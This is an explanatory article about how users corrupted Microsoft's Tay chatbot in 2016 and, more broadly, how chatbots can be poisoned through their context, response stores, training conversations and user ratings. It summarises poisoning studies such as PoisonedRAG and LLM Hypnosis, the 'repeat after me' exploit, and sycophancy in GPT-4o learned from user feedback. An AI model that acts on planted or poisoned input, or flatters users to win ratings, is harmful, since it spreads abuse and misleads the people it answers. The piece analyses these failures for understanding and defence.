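# Microsoft Tay and other chatbots corrupted by their users

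## How a chatbot can learn from the people who use it

Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it about sixteen hours later because it was posting racist and abusive tweets. Tay's website had said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", a line quoted at the time in International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. In the popular account of the failure, which takes that claim at face value, Twitter users taught the chatbot to be racist within a day.

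Users can teach a chatbot in several ways, which differ in whom they affect and how hard they are to reverse. Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it reads before it answers. Some older chatbots pick each reply from a response store, a collection of saved replies, instead of composing one. A user can therefore change what a chatbot says by putting text into its context, adding a reply to its store, supplying conversations for training, or supplying the ratings that training tries to raise.

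### Context and response stores

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Its answers still shift with the conversation, because the conversation is part of its input. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a research chatbot from Meta assembles that input. Before each reply, the system decides whether to search the internet and whether to consult its saved notes on the conversation. It adds whatever it finds to the dialogue so far, and the model writes its reply from the combined text. If a user mentions a black cat, the system may save a short note about the cat and bring it up again some turns later, without any change to the model's weights.

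Text in a chatbot's context affects the very next reply. Usually only the person who typed it notices the effect, and starting a new conversation or deleting the saved note removes it. But a chatbot that searches web pages or public posts can carry one person's words into strangers' conversations until someone removes the page or keeps the search from returning it.

Cleverbot, online since 1997, is the clearest example of a response store. It had saved about 65 million conversations when Live Science published *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, and it answered new users with what earlier humans had typed in reply to similar messages. Such a system can only say what is already in its database, and *Two are Better than One* (2016) gives this limitation as the reason for building very large databases. The paper's own database held 7 million pairs of messages and replies. Because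 the system repeats stored replies word for word, a sentence planted by one user can reach others unchanged.

Once the system indexes a planted reply, either immediately or at the next rebuild, the reply reaches anyone whose message resembles the one it answers. If the operator can find the entry, deleting it stops the system from retrieving the reply. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes a hybrid system, Tay's Chinese predecessor, also from Microsoft, which searched a store of paired messages and replies and used the same pairs to train a model that wrote its own replies. Deleting a bad pair from such a store does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

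### Training on conversations and on ratings

Training a chatbot on conversations adjusts its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. The simplest version trains the model to imitate the human side of each dialogue. As Shuster and colleagues point out, this suits conversations in which both parties talk in much the same way, but it suits an assistant badly, because an assistant that imitates its users would answer a request with another request. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to train on raw user conversations without this kind of imitation. The method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, according to the paper.

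Data poisoning is deliberately supplying training data that makes a model behave as the attacker wants. *Optimus* (2025) describes the version most relevant to chatbots, in which a developer updates the system from recent chats and attackers pose as ordinary users to get toxic conversations into the next update. If they succeed, the effect reaches everyone who receives the new version, including people who never used the old one, but only once the developer has trained and released it. Deleting the toxic conversations does not repair a model that has already trained on them. The developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) or train again without the bad data.

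Continual learning is any repeated updating of a deployed system from new data, whether at once or in batches. Online learning, a narrower term, means changing a system from each new piece of input while it is in use, with no separate release step. BlenderBot 3's makers describe it as a continual learner, and according to a footnote in their paper, it updates in large successive batches rather than online. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a small model that worked by day and retrained every night, which is still batch training, but with small batches. A chatbot that adds replies to a response store as they arrive is learning online, even though no weights change.

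A chatbot can also learn from its users through a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise, such as a thumbs-up or an accepted suggestion. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it regularly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its autocomplete model with a reward that encourages suggestions programmers accept and discourages showing ones they don't.

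When a chatbot learns from votes, its users choose among responses the model has produced and do not write the text it learns from. This is a weaker safeguard than it looks. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in laboratory tests on models with about 7 billion weights that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could get a retrained model to assert invented facts to all its users.

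The signal can also mislead when nobody means any harm. In one experiment by Kongsilp, simulated customers could not see whether the system had done what they asked. They thanked it anyway, and 80% of the attempts it then learned from were failures. As with training on conversations, the effect appears in the next release, affects everyone who gets it, and goes away when the developer restores an earlier checkpoint. The developer also has to change or drop the misleading signal, or the next round of training will bring the fault back.

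### One reply in a million

Suppose a chatbot stores a million replies, each paired with a message, and always returns the reply whose message most closely matches the user's. Someone pairs an offensive reply with a common question, worded exactly as people ask it. If no other entry matches as well, the next person who asks the question will receive the offensive reply. It doesn't matter that this reply is only a millionth of the store, because the chatbot uses only the best match. If one message in 200 asks this question and the chatbot answers 100,000 messages a day, it will give the offensive reply 500 times a day.

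A single planted reply has somewhat less influence in a real store. Live Science quotes an estimate by Cleverbot's designer that perhaps tens of thousands of people had at some point answered "how are you?", so a new reply to that question competes with many others. XiaoIce retrieved up to 400 candidates from its paired store, ranked them together with candidates from other sources, and chose at random among those that scored above a threshold. If 400 candidates cleared the threshold, a planted reply among them would have a one in 400 chance of being chosen, which is still 2,500 times its share of the store. An unusual question with no saved answers yet is presumably easier to exploit.

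Much the same is true of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model retrieves passages from a database and answers from them. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports an experiment with a database of 2,681,468 clean texts. Planting five texts for each target question, or about two per million clean texts, produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack that needs only one planted text per question.

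If the offensive reply is instead one of a million training examples, it may well leave no trace. It gives the weights one push out of a million in each pass through the data, and the other examples may push the same way, the opposite way, or be unrelated. A larger number of bad examples may do harm. *Optimus* cites earlier work in which it was enough for toxic conversations to make up 1% of the training set, which here would be 10,000 examples. Developers also cannot count on bad examples cancelling out as random mistakes tend to, because hostile users may all push in one direction. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stresses that bad data from a public chatbot depends on who the user is and can be hostile as well as careless. No general rule converts a share of the data into a change in behaviour, so the only way to know the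 effect of the suspect examples is to train one model with them and one without, then compare the two.

### Corruption, dictation and provocation

User input corrupts a system when it causes an unwanted change in the system's later outputs to other people. A screenshot of a chatbot saying something vile is weak evidence of corruption, because there are two easier ways to get one.

Users can dictate a chatbot's output by telling it to repeat their words. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) attributed some of Tay's offensive tweets to users who asked it to repeat what they had written, and described others as the chatbot's own. A dictated tweet is as public and offensive as any other, but posting it may not change the chatbot at all, and the next person to write to it may notice nothing.

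Provocation is harder to tell apart from learning, because the user doesn't supply the chatbot's words. Instead, the user leads a frozen model into a bad answer with loaded questions or by steering it step by step. To separate the two, an experimenter has to send identical messages to a copy that can learn and a copy that can't. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* and found that the frozen copies already complied with about a third of the harmful requests. Updating after each message added 13 percentage points on average, so most of the bad behaviour in that experiment was provocation.

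None of this was corruption, because the experimental system discarded its updates at the end of each session, so no other user would have encountered them. Conversely, a frozen model that retrieves public posts can pass one user's abuse on to strangers without learning anything. Dictation can also become corruption later, if the operator saves the dictated lines in a response store or trains the next version on the logs.

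### Stopping a fault

A developer can examine a newly trained version of a model before anyone uses it. The tests and approvals the new version must pass before release form a release gate. OpenAI's gate in 2025 consisted of automated tests, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. A gate can also be quick. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns user reactions to its coding model Composer into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if the results are good, all within about five hours. Either gate stops only the faults that someone thought to test for or was willing to act on.

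In online learning, a user's input affects the chatbot with no release step in between, but the operator can still filter content. XiaoIce's developers removed query-response pairs with inappropriate content before indexing the store, and BlenderBot 3 ran safety checks on both the user's message and its own reply.

When a fault gets through, developers usually roll the chatbot back to an earlier version. This undoes changes to the model's weights because developers keep checkpoints. It doesn't remove a poisoned web page, a saved note or a planted reply, which are outside the model and will still be there after the rollback.

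Two quantities help compare these very different cases. One is the delay before a user's input takes effect. Text in the context takes effect within seconds. Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint of its autocomplete model and collect the data for the next training step. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in roughly a year, so a thumbs-up there might take months to have any influence. A longer delay leaves time for thorough checks before the input takes effect. It also keeps an attacker from finding out quickly which attempts worked.

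The number of messages a chatbot sends while faulty is its output rate multiplied by the time taken to notice and stop the fault. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* gives Tay's total as more than 96,000 tweets. Over sixteen hours, that is about 6,000 an hour, only some of them offensive. For the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025, only the time is public. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April, started the rollback on 28 April and took about 24 hours to complete it. Even at Tay's rate, those five or so days would mean about 720,000 replies, and ChatGPT was answering far more people than Tay did.

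## Tay in March 2016: launch, failure and shutdown

### What Microsoft built

Tay grew out of the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that young people talked to XiaoIce for fun, or for comfort when they had lost a job or had a broken heart. Microsoft counted 40 million users in March 2016, according to Public Radio Tulsa (2016), although Fortune (2016) gave 15 million on the day Tay came out. Peter Lee, then the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company wanted to know whether a chatbot of this kind would be as captivating in a radically different culture, and that Tay was its first attempt to find out.

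Tay was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24 and had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. People could write to it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, play simple games with it, or send it a photograph to comment on. Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led its development, told BuzzFeed News that Tay was "really designed to be entertainment" and that it had "positions on things". XiaoIce already had some of this character. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that XiaoIce's developers deliberately made it opinionated and unpredictable because they assumed people want more from a conversation than efficiency. Designing a chatbot this way makes it harder to tell later whether it is being cheeky or has gone wrong.

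Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the chatbot's website, where Microsoft said it had built Tay mainly from anonymised public data, along with material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the public data, according to a line Wyciślik-Wilson quoted after the shutdown. As New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) complains, Microsoft described the data only in the most general terms, so outsiders couldn't check how much offensive text it already contained before any user wrote to Tay.

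Lee wrote that the team had put in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*) that there were filters for vulgarity. Tay also had canned answers for some topics, such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Microsoft could therefore protect topics it anticipated. In *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, Sinders (2016) listed topics she believed it had left unprotected, including rape, domestic violence and Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game world.

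Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, but didn't make clear who would notice the improvement. On the website, the sentence continued "so the experience can be more personalized for you". In a privacy notice quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft mentioned a simple profile of each user and said it might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service. A profile would affect only one user, and saved conversations might not change Tay until a later update, so neither amounted to a promise that users could change Tay's replies to strangers within hours. London wouldn't tell BuzzFeed News how the learning worked and called it "part of the special sauce".

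### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Accounts of when Tay started and stopped are consistent if their clock times are Eastern. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, a history that the site's users can edit, gives 8:14 am for the first tweet without naming a time zone. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* says Tay signed off shortly after midnight on Thursday, and New America counts 16 hours between the first message and the last. Sixteen hours before shortly after midnight is shortly after 8 am, which matches Know Your Meme's time. The date given for the shutdown also varies, probably because it was still Wednesday evening at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle when Tay stopped.

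| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 23 March, 8:14 am | Tay posts its first tweet, a greeting to the world |
| Wednesday, about 2 pm | Someone shares Tay on the message board 4chan, and users start posting screenshots of offensive exchanges |
| Wednesday, later in the day | Microsoft begins deleting tweets, and Tay's answers about Gamergate become nearly uniform |
| Thursday 24 March, shortly after midnight | Tay signs off with a tweet about humans needing sleep |
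| Thursday morning | Microsoft issues a statement and is still deleting tweets |
| Friday 25 March | Lee publishes his apology |
| Wednesday 30 March | Tay returns by accident |

Tay's conversations on Wednesday morning seem to have been harmless. A radio reporter who wrote to it that morning found the conversation futile, and at one point Tay asked whether "Gluten Free" was a human religion. The afternoon thread about Tay appeared on 4chan's /pol/ board, whose users are known for provocation. It drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots, according to Know Your Meme, and many of the messages that its readers sent to Tay were about Hitler or Gamergate. The screenshots suggest that Tay's first offensive tweet came on Wednesday afternoon, though the exact time is uncertain. Users appear not to have found the command that made Tay repeat their words until about 7:50 pm, a little over four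 hours before Tay went offline.

By then, or soon after, Tay had praised Hitler, called for genocide and spread conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also posted a sexual insult about Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, after another user prompted it. Neff and Nagy describe users sending pictures to Tay's photo feature to prompt inappropriate comments about Hitler.

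Microsoft spent hours deleting Tay's worst tweets, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) had added a note about the deletions by 6:50 am on Thursday. The deletions continued later that morning, when a tweet linking the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler disappeared while the Post's reporter was writing about it. Quartz reported that Microsoft also blocked some of the users who had provoked such tweets.

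The Post also noticed apparent repairs to Tay while it was still running. In one early reply Tay seemed to side with Gamergate. Later it answered questions on the subject with one of a couple of almost identical lines that condemned Gamergate and called for equal treatment of all genders. Somebody at Microsoft probably added a canned answer during the day, which would explain the repetition, though the tweets are the only evidence. A tweet in which Tay professed to love feminism, reproduced in International Business Times UK, is weaker evidence of editing. Tay had also posted violent abuse of feminists, but it gave two completely different opinions of Caitlyn Jenner in a single conversation, so the contradiction over feminism could have arisen without editing.

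### A hundred tweets a minute

On 24 March, MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that Tay had posted over 96,000 tweets. Neff and Nagy found approximately 93,000 on the account at the end of April. Deletions would explain the drop. They would total about 3,000 tweets, or about 7,000 counting the 4,200 that Tay posted during its brief return on 30 March. It is unclear how many of these were offensive, since Microsoft may also have deleted the repeated tweets of 30 March.

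Tay posted about 6,000 tweets an hour, or 100 a minute, in addition to its conversations on Kik and GroupMe. A moderator who took ten seconds to read each tweet and the message it answered could check six a minute, so Microsoft would have needed about 17 people reading without a break, and more at busy times. A company of its size could have afforded this for a few days. In Fortune (2016), the technology writer Azeem Azhar similarly suggested manual moderation for the first few days, even if it slowed Tay's replies.

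If a filter had held back two tweets in every hundred for a person to approve, a single moderator could have kept up. But it would have been difficult to choose which tweets to hold back. New America reports that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied, "It was made up". A list of forbidden words applied to Tay's tweets would have let this reply through, because it contains no slur or sensitive name. To catch it, the filter would have had to check the user's question as well.

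Deleting Tay's tweets was a poor substitute for preventing them, because people had already taken screenshots. At 100 tweets a minute, Tay posted another 3,000 for every half hour Microsoft spent deciding whether to switch it off.

### The apology and the accidental return

Microsoft's explanation changed between Thursday and Friday. In a statement that The Verge had added to its article by 10:52 am on Thursday, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson also told eWeek on Thursday that some users had made a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On Friday Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. The difference matters because a developer can patch a vulnerability and relaunch, but a chatbot that learns whatever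 the public feeds it needs a different design, or at least someone to check what it has learned.

Lee's post apologized more fully than companies often do. He was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", and took full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for not foreseeing it. He promised Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

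Lee did not name the oversight, as the Post pointed out at the time. The repeat command is an obvious candidate, but Lee also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which sounds like learning from users, so his post fits either explanation. He also did not say why the filters had failed, or why Tay kept running for about ten hours after the 4chan thread began.

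Tay came back five days later, on 30 March. The account started to post "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and it sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before Microsoft turned it off, according to Know Your Meme. That is 280 a minute, nearly three times the average on launch day. Because the tweets mentioned Tay's own username, they filled its followers' feeds. Microsoft told CNBC that it had reactivated the account by mistake. Snopes says this happened while the company was working on Tay's programming, and by 31 March the account was private.

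Nobody had taught Tay to do this. The line reads like a stock reply to people who write too quickly, and no limit on Tay's output seems to have stopped the loop once it began. A version that Microsoft was still working on had reached the public without passing a release gate (see the previous section). Lee's promise about malicious intent would not have helped, because no malicious intent was involved.

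### Who was to blame

Microsoft's phrase "coordinated attack" had some basis. Members of 4chan and 8chan, a similar message board, showed one another screenshots and explained how to use the repeat command, according to press reports that Neff and Nagy cite. But the phrase suggests more planning than anyone needed, because the results were public and a user could copy them with one tweet. BuzzFeed News describes a user who joined in after seeing that others could get Tay to say pretty much anything.

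Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) looked at a small sample of headlines and found that a surprising amount of the coverage presented Tay as an innocent corrupted by Twitter. Most of those articles also stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen what happened.

People who built bots were harder on the company. Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software for a living, thought the users had behaved normally, since people like to find out where a machine breaks. She argued that if users can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw", and the designer is responsible for it. She also objected to putting such a bot on Twitter, given its history of harassment, especially of women. Quinn made a similar point in a tweet about Tay's insult, saying that designers had failed if, in 2016, they weren't asking how someone could use their product to hurt people.

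Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, also held that Microsoft should have known better, because the state of the art was already higher. But she credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted it with Tony Veale, another maker of Twitter bots, who had insisted at a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency.

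Other bots had turned offensive before Tay, which raises the question of whether Microsoft could have foreseen the failure. The Washington Post's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* (2016) collected examples. IBM's question-answering system Watson, for instance, started to swear after a researcher fed it the Urban Dictionary, an online collection of slang, and his team had to remove the dictionary. The precedent is loose, since the researcher chose the text himself and nobody was attacking Watson, but the incident showed years before Tay that a system can learn words without learning when to use them. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) describes a broader problem with any software that deals directly with the public and changes in response to its interactions, and holds the developers responsible for combining the two.

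In Microsoft's defence, it had run similar bots in China and Japan and, as BuzzFeed News noted, had never seen anything like this. But Neff and Nagy observe that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, and New America adds that speech in China is more restricted. By Lee's own account, Microsoft launched Tay to find out whether XiaoIce's success would carry over to a very different culture, so it could not take XiaoIce's good behaviour as evidence that Tay would be safe.

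Critics proposed remedies of varying quality. Azhar thought a blacklist of terms wouldn't have been hard to make, and he was surely right. But in a discussion that Autostraddle published, a bot maker replied in effect that who was speaking, and where, mattered more than the bad words themselves. An insult that a bot sends to a named person in front of thousands of followers is different from the same word in a private chat.

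Motherboard took a more contrary view, arguing that Tay had succeeded in reflecting its users rather than its designers, as intended. The article contrasted Tay with Apple's assistant Siri, which had no good answer to questions about rape, presumably because its programmers hadn't thought of them. But Tay's designers had also shaped it by commissioning the comedians' lines, choosing the public data and deciding that Eric Garner needed a prepared answer. What they overlooked therefore affected Tay, much as the oversights of Siri's programmers had affected Siri.

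### How Twitter users saw Tay

Neff and Nagy explored the question of blame by studying how ordinary users saw Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. Each tweet carried one of three hashtags about Tay and commented on its actions or personality. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their separate impressions to look for blind spots.

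They found two broad reactions. Some users saw Tay as a victim and attributed nearly all the power over events to people. Their tweets described it as a naive creature that people had spoiled, or as a mirror of society, and blamed humanity, Twitter or millennials. Others saw Tay as a threat and attributed that power to the technology, comparing it to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

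Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfying. They extend the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which a person gets something done through someone else. In what they call symbiotic agency, people act through a technology, which also shapes what they can do. A user who wanted to shock strangers could do so through Tay, but only because of functions Microsoft had built. How people imagined Tay also mattered. Many took it for an objective picture of humanity, which its designers had never intended.

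Treating the tweets as a joint product of the users and the machine is persuasive as a description, and it explains why attributing them to either alone leaves something out. It is less useful for dividing the blame. Only Microsoft could change the filters, choose the platform or switch Tay off, and users did not gain those powers by helping to produce the tweets.

The study can't determine what happened inside Tay, and Neff and Nagy say that explaining it was not their goal. They still write that Tay's learning algorithms "replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter very quickly", which a sample of users' comments can't establish. They don't report how many of the 1,000 tweets fell under each theme, so readers can't tell which reaction was more common. The sample also covers about two weeks, but Tay was properly online for only the first sixteen hours. Many of the people in the sample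 must have been reacting to screenshots and news stories, and may never have exchanged messages with Tay.

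## Whether Tay learned its offensive tweets or repeated them on command

Microsoft's apology did not explain how Tay came to post its offensive tweets, so outsiders had to work it out from the tweets. They proposed four explanations. Users may have dictated the tweets with the command "repeat after me". Tay may have picked up replies from hostile users and given them to other people. The offensive material may already have been in the public data Microsoft used to build Tay. Or Tay may have agreed with whatever people asked it, or combined scraps of ordinary text into offensive statements.

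More than one of these explanations could be true, each for different tweets. But Tay is a case of corruption only if it learned from hostile users and its replies to other people changed as a result. Each explanation would leave different evidence. A dictated tweet has a command just above it in the thread. A learned reply should be absent in the morning and appear later, in conversations with people who had not taught it. Material from the original data could appear within minutes of the launch. A reply that simply agreed with a user should look harmless without the user's question.

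In *TayAndYou*, Smerity argued that the original data had made Tay toxic before it had any contact with the public, and that the media preferred another explanation. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was closer to the view that Tay recombined scraps of text. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described Tay's method as "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" and thought "learning" was the wrong name for it. He believed that the strings included text from users but gave no evidence for this.

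### Thomas's reconstruction

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, published a detailed reconstruction on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Another blogger, Davi Ottenheimer, had noticed people on Twitter telling Tay to repeat things. Thomas followed up on this and found 4chan users explaining how to do it.

According to Thomas, the first thread about Tay on the /pol/ board began at 11:00. He gives no time zone, but Know Your Meme dates the thread to about 2 pm Eastern, so he was probably using Pacific time. For nearly six hours the participants goaded Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered "repeat after me" by chance. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with proof that they worked.

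Thomas concludes that the hours of trolling did not poison Tay, but his evidence is not enough to support this. He shows the kind of messages the trolls sent and mentions the replies that made them laugh, but he doesn't check whether Tay's replies to people uninvolved in the trolling changed between morning and afternoon. If a small share of those replies had changed, the 4chan posts would not have revealed it, because people there posted the exchanges they found funny. The chronology is still useful because it suggests that the trolls had no reliable way to choose Tay's words until early evening.

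In the original version of his post, Thomas claimed that dictation had poisoned Tay as well. He wrote that the dictated text went into Tay's language system, where it could be reused, and that Tay used the foul phrases more as the trolls kept talking to it. In that case, Tay would have learned from dictation. But he withdrew the claim in an update at 5:25 pm Pacific time, after searching for later uses of the dictated text and finding none. Tay seemed to repeat the words only straight after the command, and the trolls then spread screenshots of the result. Thomas left the original paragraph above the correction, so a hurried reader may miss that he withdrew the claim.

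Thomas's failed search is modest evidence, especially since Microsoft was deleting tweets and he doesn't say how many he looked at. Dictated phrases would also have been hard to spot if Tay reworded them. But thousands of people were watching Tay for anything outrageous and would have been eager to share an example of it later repeating one user's dictated line to a stranger, and nobody seems to have produced one.

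### When the hostile tweets appeared

One sequence of four tweets does look like a record of Tay being taught. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reproduces it as a sample of what Tay wrote while learning from people. In the first tweet, timestamped 8:32 pm on 23 March, Tay calls humans super cool. In the other three, timestamped between 8:59 and 11:45 the next morning, it says it hates everybody, then feminists, then Jews.

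The times on the four tweets can't be American, because Tay was already offline by that morning in the United States. Tay ran from 8:14 am until shortly after midnight, Eastern time, and a twelve-hour shift best fits all four tweets into that period. That puts the friendly tweet at 8:32 am, eighteen minutes after the launch, and the hostile ones at 8:59 pm, 11:41 pm and 11:45 pm. If Thomas's times are Pacific, instructions for dictating to Tay had been on 4chan since 7:55 pm Eastern, about an hour before the first hostile tweet.

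All three hostile tweets therefore came after the command was public. Tay may or may not have been repeating users' words in these tweets, but because users could by then make it do so, the sequence is not evidence of learning. Rivas and colleagues also write that Tay went from the first tweet to the second "in minutes", but their own timestamps put the two more than twelve hours apart.

### Where the command came from

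It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the repeat command into Tay or Tay somehow picked it up. Thomas thought somebody had written it as a rule, because a program that has learned to chat wouldn't take an order so literally. Tay's near-identical answers about Gamergate suggest it had other hand-written rules. Thomas guessed that developers had used the command for testing and forgotten to remove it, so he blamed poor quality control.

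In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Tay's "repeat after me" rule came from ALICE, a free chatbot that replies using hand-written rules in a format called AIML. A reader had told him that AIML bots of the late 1990s had the same feature. He found a copy of ALICE's rules online with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", then tried the phrases on a public version of the chatbot.

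The results don't fit his inference well. "Repeat this" did make ALICE echo whatever followed. But "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, produced only three dots, and in the copy of the rules it led to a refusal to play word games. Tay also behaved differently from ALICE. Ottenheimer's *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) describes an exchange in which the user gave the command, Tay replied that it would do its best "to copy and paste", the user supplied the text, and Tay posted it. Thomas allowed that Microsoft might have used a similar library instead of ALICE. That is possible, but an echo command is so easy to write that Microsoft didn't need to borrow one.

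Tay's repeat command may have had a more ordinary origin, as a game like those in XiaoIce, its Chinese predecessor. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, XiaoIce had 230 skills by 2018, most of them with hand-written rules, and users could start some of them by typing a command. One was a tongue-twister game. Tay also played games with its users, and a game of repeating what someone says would have fitted easily among them. If the command was a deliberate feature, Microsoft's mistake was to think it harmless on Twitter, and better quality control might not have caught that mistake.

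Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code, its test results or Microsoft's procedures. He said that he might be wrong and hoped somebody would produce contrary evidence. Ottenheimer nevertheless cited Thomas's posts as "scientific proof".

### How much of it was dictation

Ottenheimer makes the boldest claim, saying that he analysed tens of thousands of items and that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. If he is right, the popular account of Tay is mostly wrong. But he doesn't say how many objectionable tweets he found, how he identified them or how many were exceptions. Elsewhere in the same post he says that any objectionable statement began with someone typing "repeat after me", which would leave no exceptions. He calls the examples he shared a "small non-random sample". His conclusion also isn't independent of Thomas's, since Thomas started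 from Ottenheimer's lead and Ottenheimer then used Thomas as confirmation.

flyingpenguin also presents The Verge as having reached the same conclusion, which it hadn't. In the copy of The Verge's article kept by the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on AI failures, the reporter says that a search of Tay's tweets showed "many" of the nastiest to be copies of what users had written. The next paragraph begins with "However" and says that some of the weirder ones came out unprompted. Business Insider likewise wrote that users had dictated some of the offensive comments but not all, and Quartz thought it unclear how much Tay had learned.

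No one appears to have published a count of how many of Tay's offensive tweets were repeated on command. A useful count would require taking a random sample of Tay's tweets, identifying the offensive ones by a stated rule, and checking the thread above each for a command. The Verge searched Tay's own tweets, but its article gives no figures. The study of Twitter users' perceptions of Tay used a sample of tweets about the chatbot, not tweets by it.

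It would be hard to count the dictated tweets now. Gizmodo reported that Microsoft had deleted nearly all of the offensive tweets, leaving screenshots, some of which might be fake. Screenshots also make dictation look rarer than it was. Ottenheimer explains that a user who had dictated a tweet would capture only the last step, so the words seemed to be Tay's own. Thomas therefore refused at first to accept Business Insider's screenshots as evidence of undictated tweets, but he changed his mind about one after finding the complete thread in Google's cache.

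### The undictated tweets

A user who had been having a long and rather dull conversation with Tay asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The question was innocent, and the user had not commanded Tay to repeat anything.

A later retelling in the AI Incident Database uses this reply as its example of Tay having "internalized" the trolls' language. But the reply shows only that nobody dictated the sentence. To show that Tay learned it that day, someone would have to find an earlier message it could have come from, or establish that Tay would have answered differently that morning. Learning is possible, since 4chan users had been sending Tay messages about Hitler, but Hitler was already a common subject online before 23 March. The Mary Sue's *Microsoft’s Youth-Focused Chatbot Learned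 Racism From the Internet*, which accepts the learning story in its headline, calls the remark a fairly standard online sentiment about atheism. If so, it could easily have been in the public data.

Thomas thought Tay's software had assembled the remark. He suggested that if Tay had been asked whether Gervais was a Christian, it might have replied that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. A program that fills a sentence pattern with loosely associated names will sometimes produce an insult that nobody has typed to it. He added that the remark was milder than the tweets that had caused the scandal, most of which he still believed users had dictated to Tay.

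Tay's reply to "Did the Holocaust happen?", "It was made up", is worse in content but weaker as evidence of learning. The same words would be a reasonable answer to a question about a rumour or a ghost story. A chatbot that matched the form of the question and gave too little weight to the word "Holocaust" could have produced Holocaust denial from an innocent saved reply. The reply is too short to show whether this happened or whether Tay took real Holocaust denial from its original data or from 4chan that afternoon.

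Other notorious replies have the same weakness. The Sociable quotes a user who asked Tay whether it supported genocide and got the answer "I do indeed", which the article describes as learned. But "I do indeed" is a stock way of agreeing with any question that begins "Do you". Rivas and colleagues list a photograph of a Nazi leader that Tay captioned "swag alert", which would also have been harmless on a different photograph. XiaoIce's designers write that even a simple "Yes" can cause offence in the wrong context.

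Some tweets can't be analysed even this far. In one of the most quoted, Tay blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September and said that Hitler would have done a better job than the current president. The Mary Sue and Rivas and colleagues both reproduce the tweet without the message Tay was answering, so a reader can't tell whether Tay was repeating a user's words.

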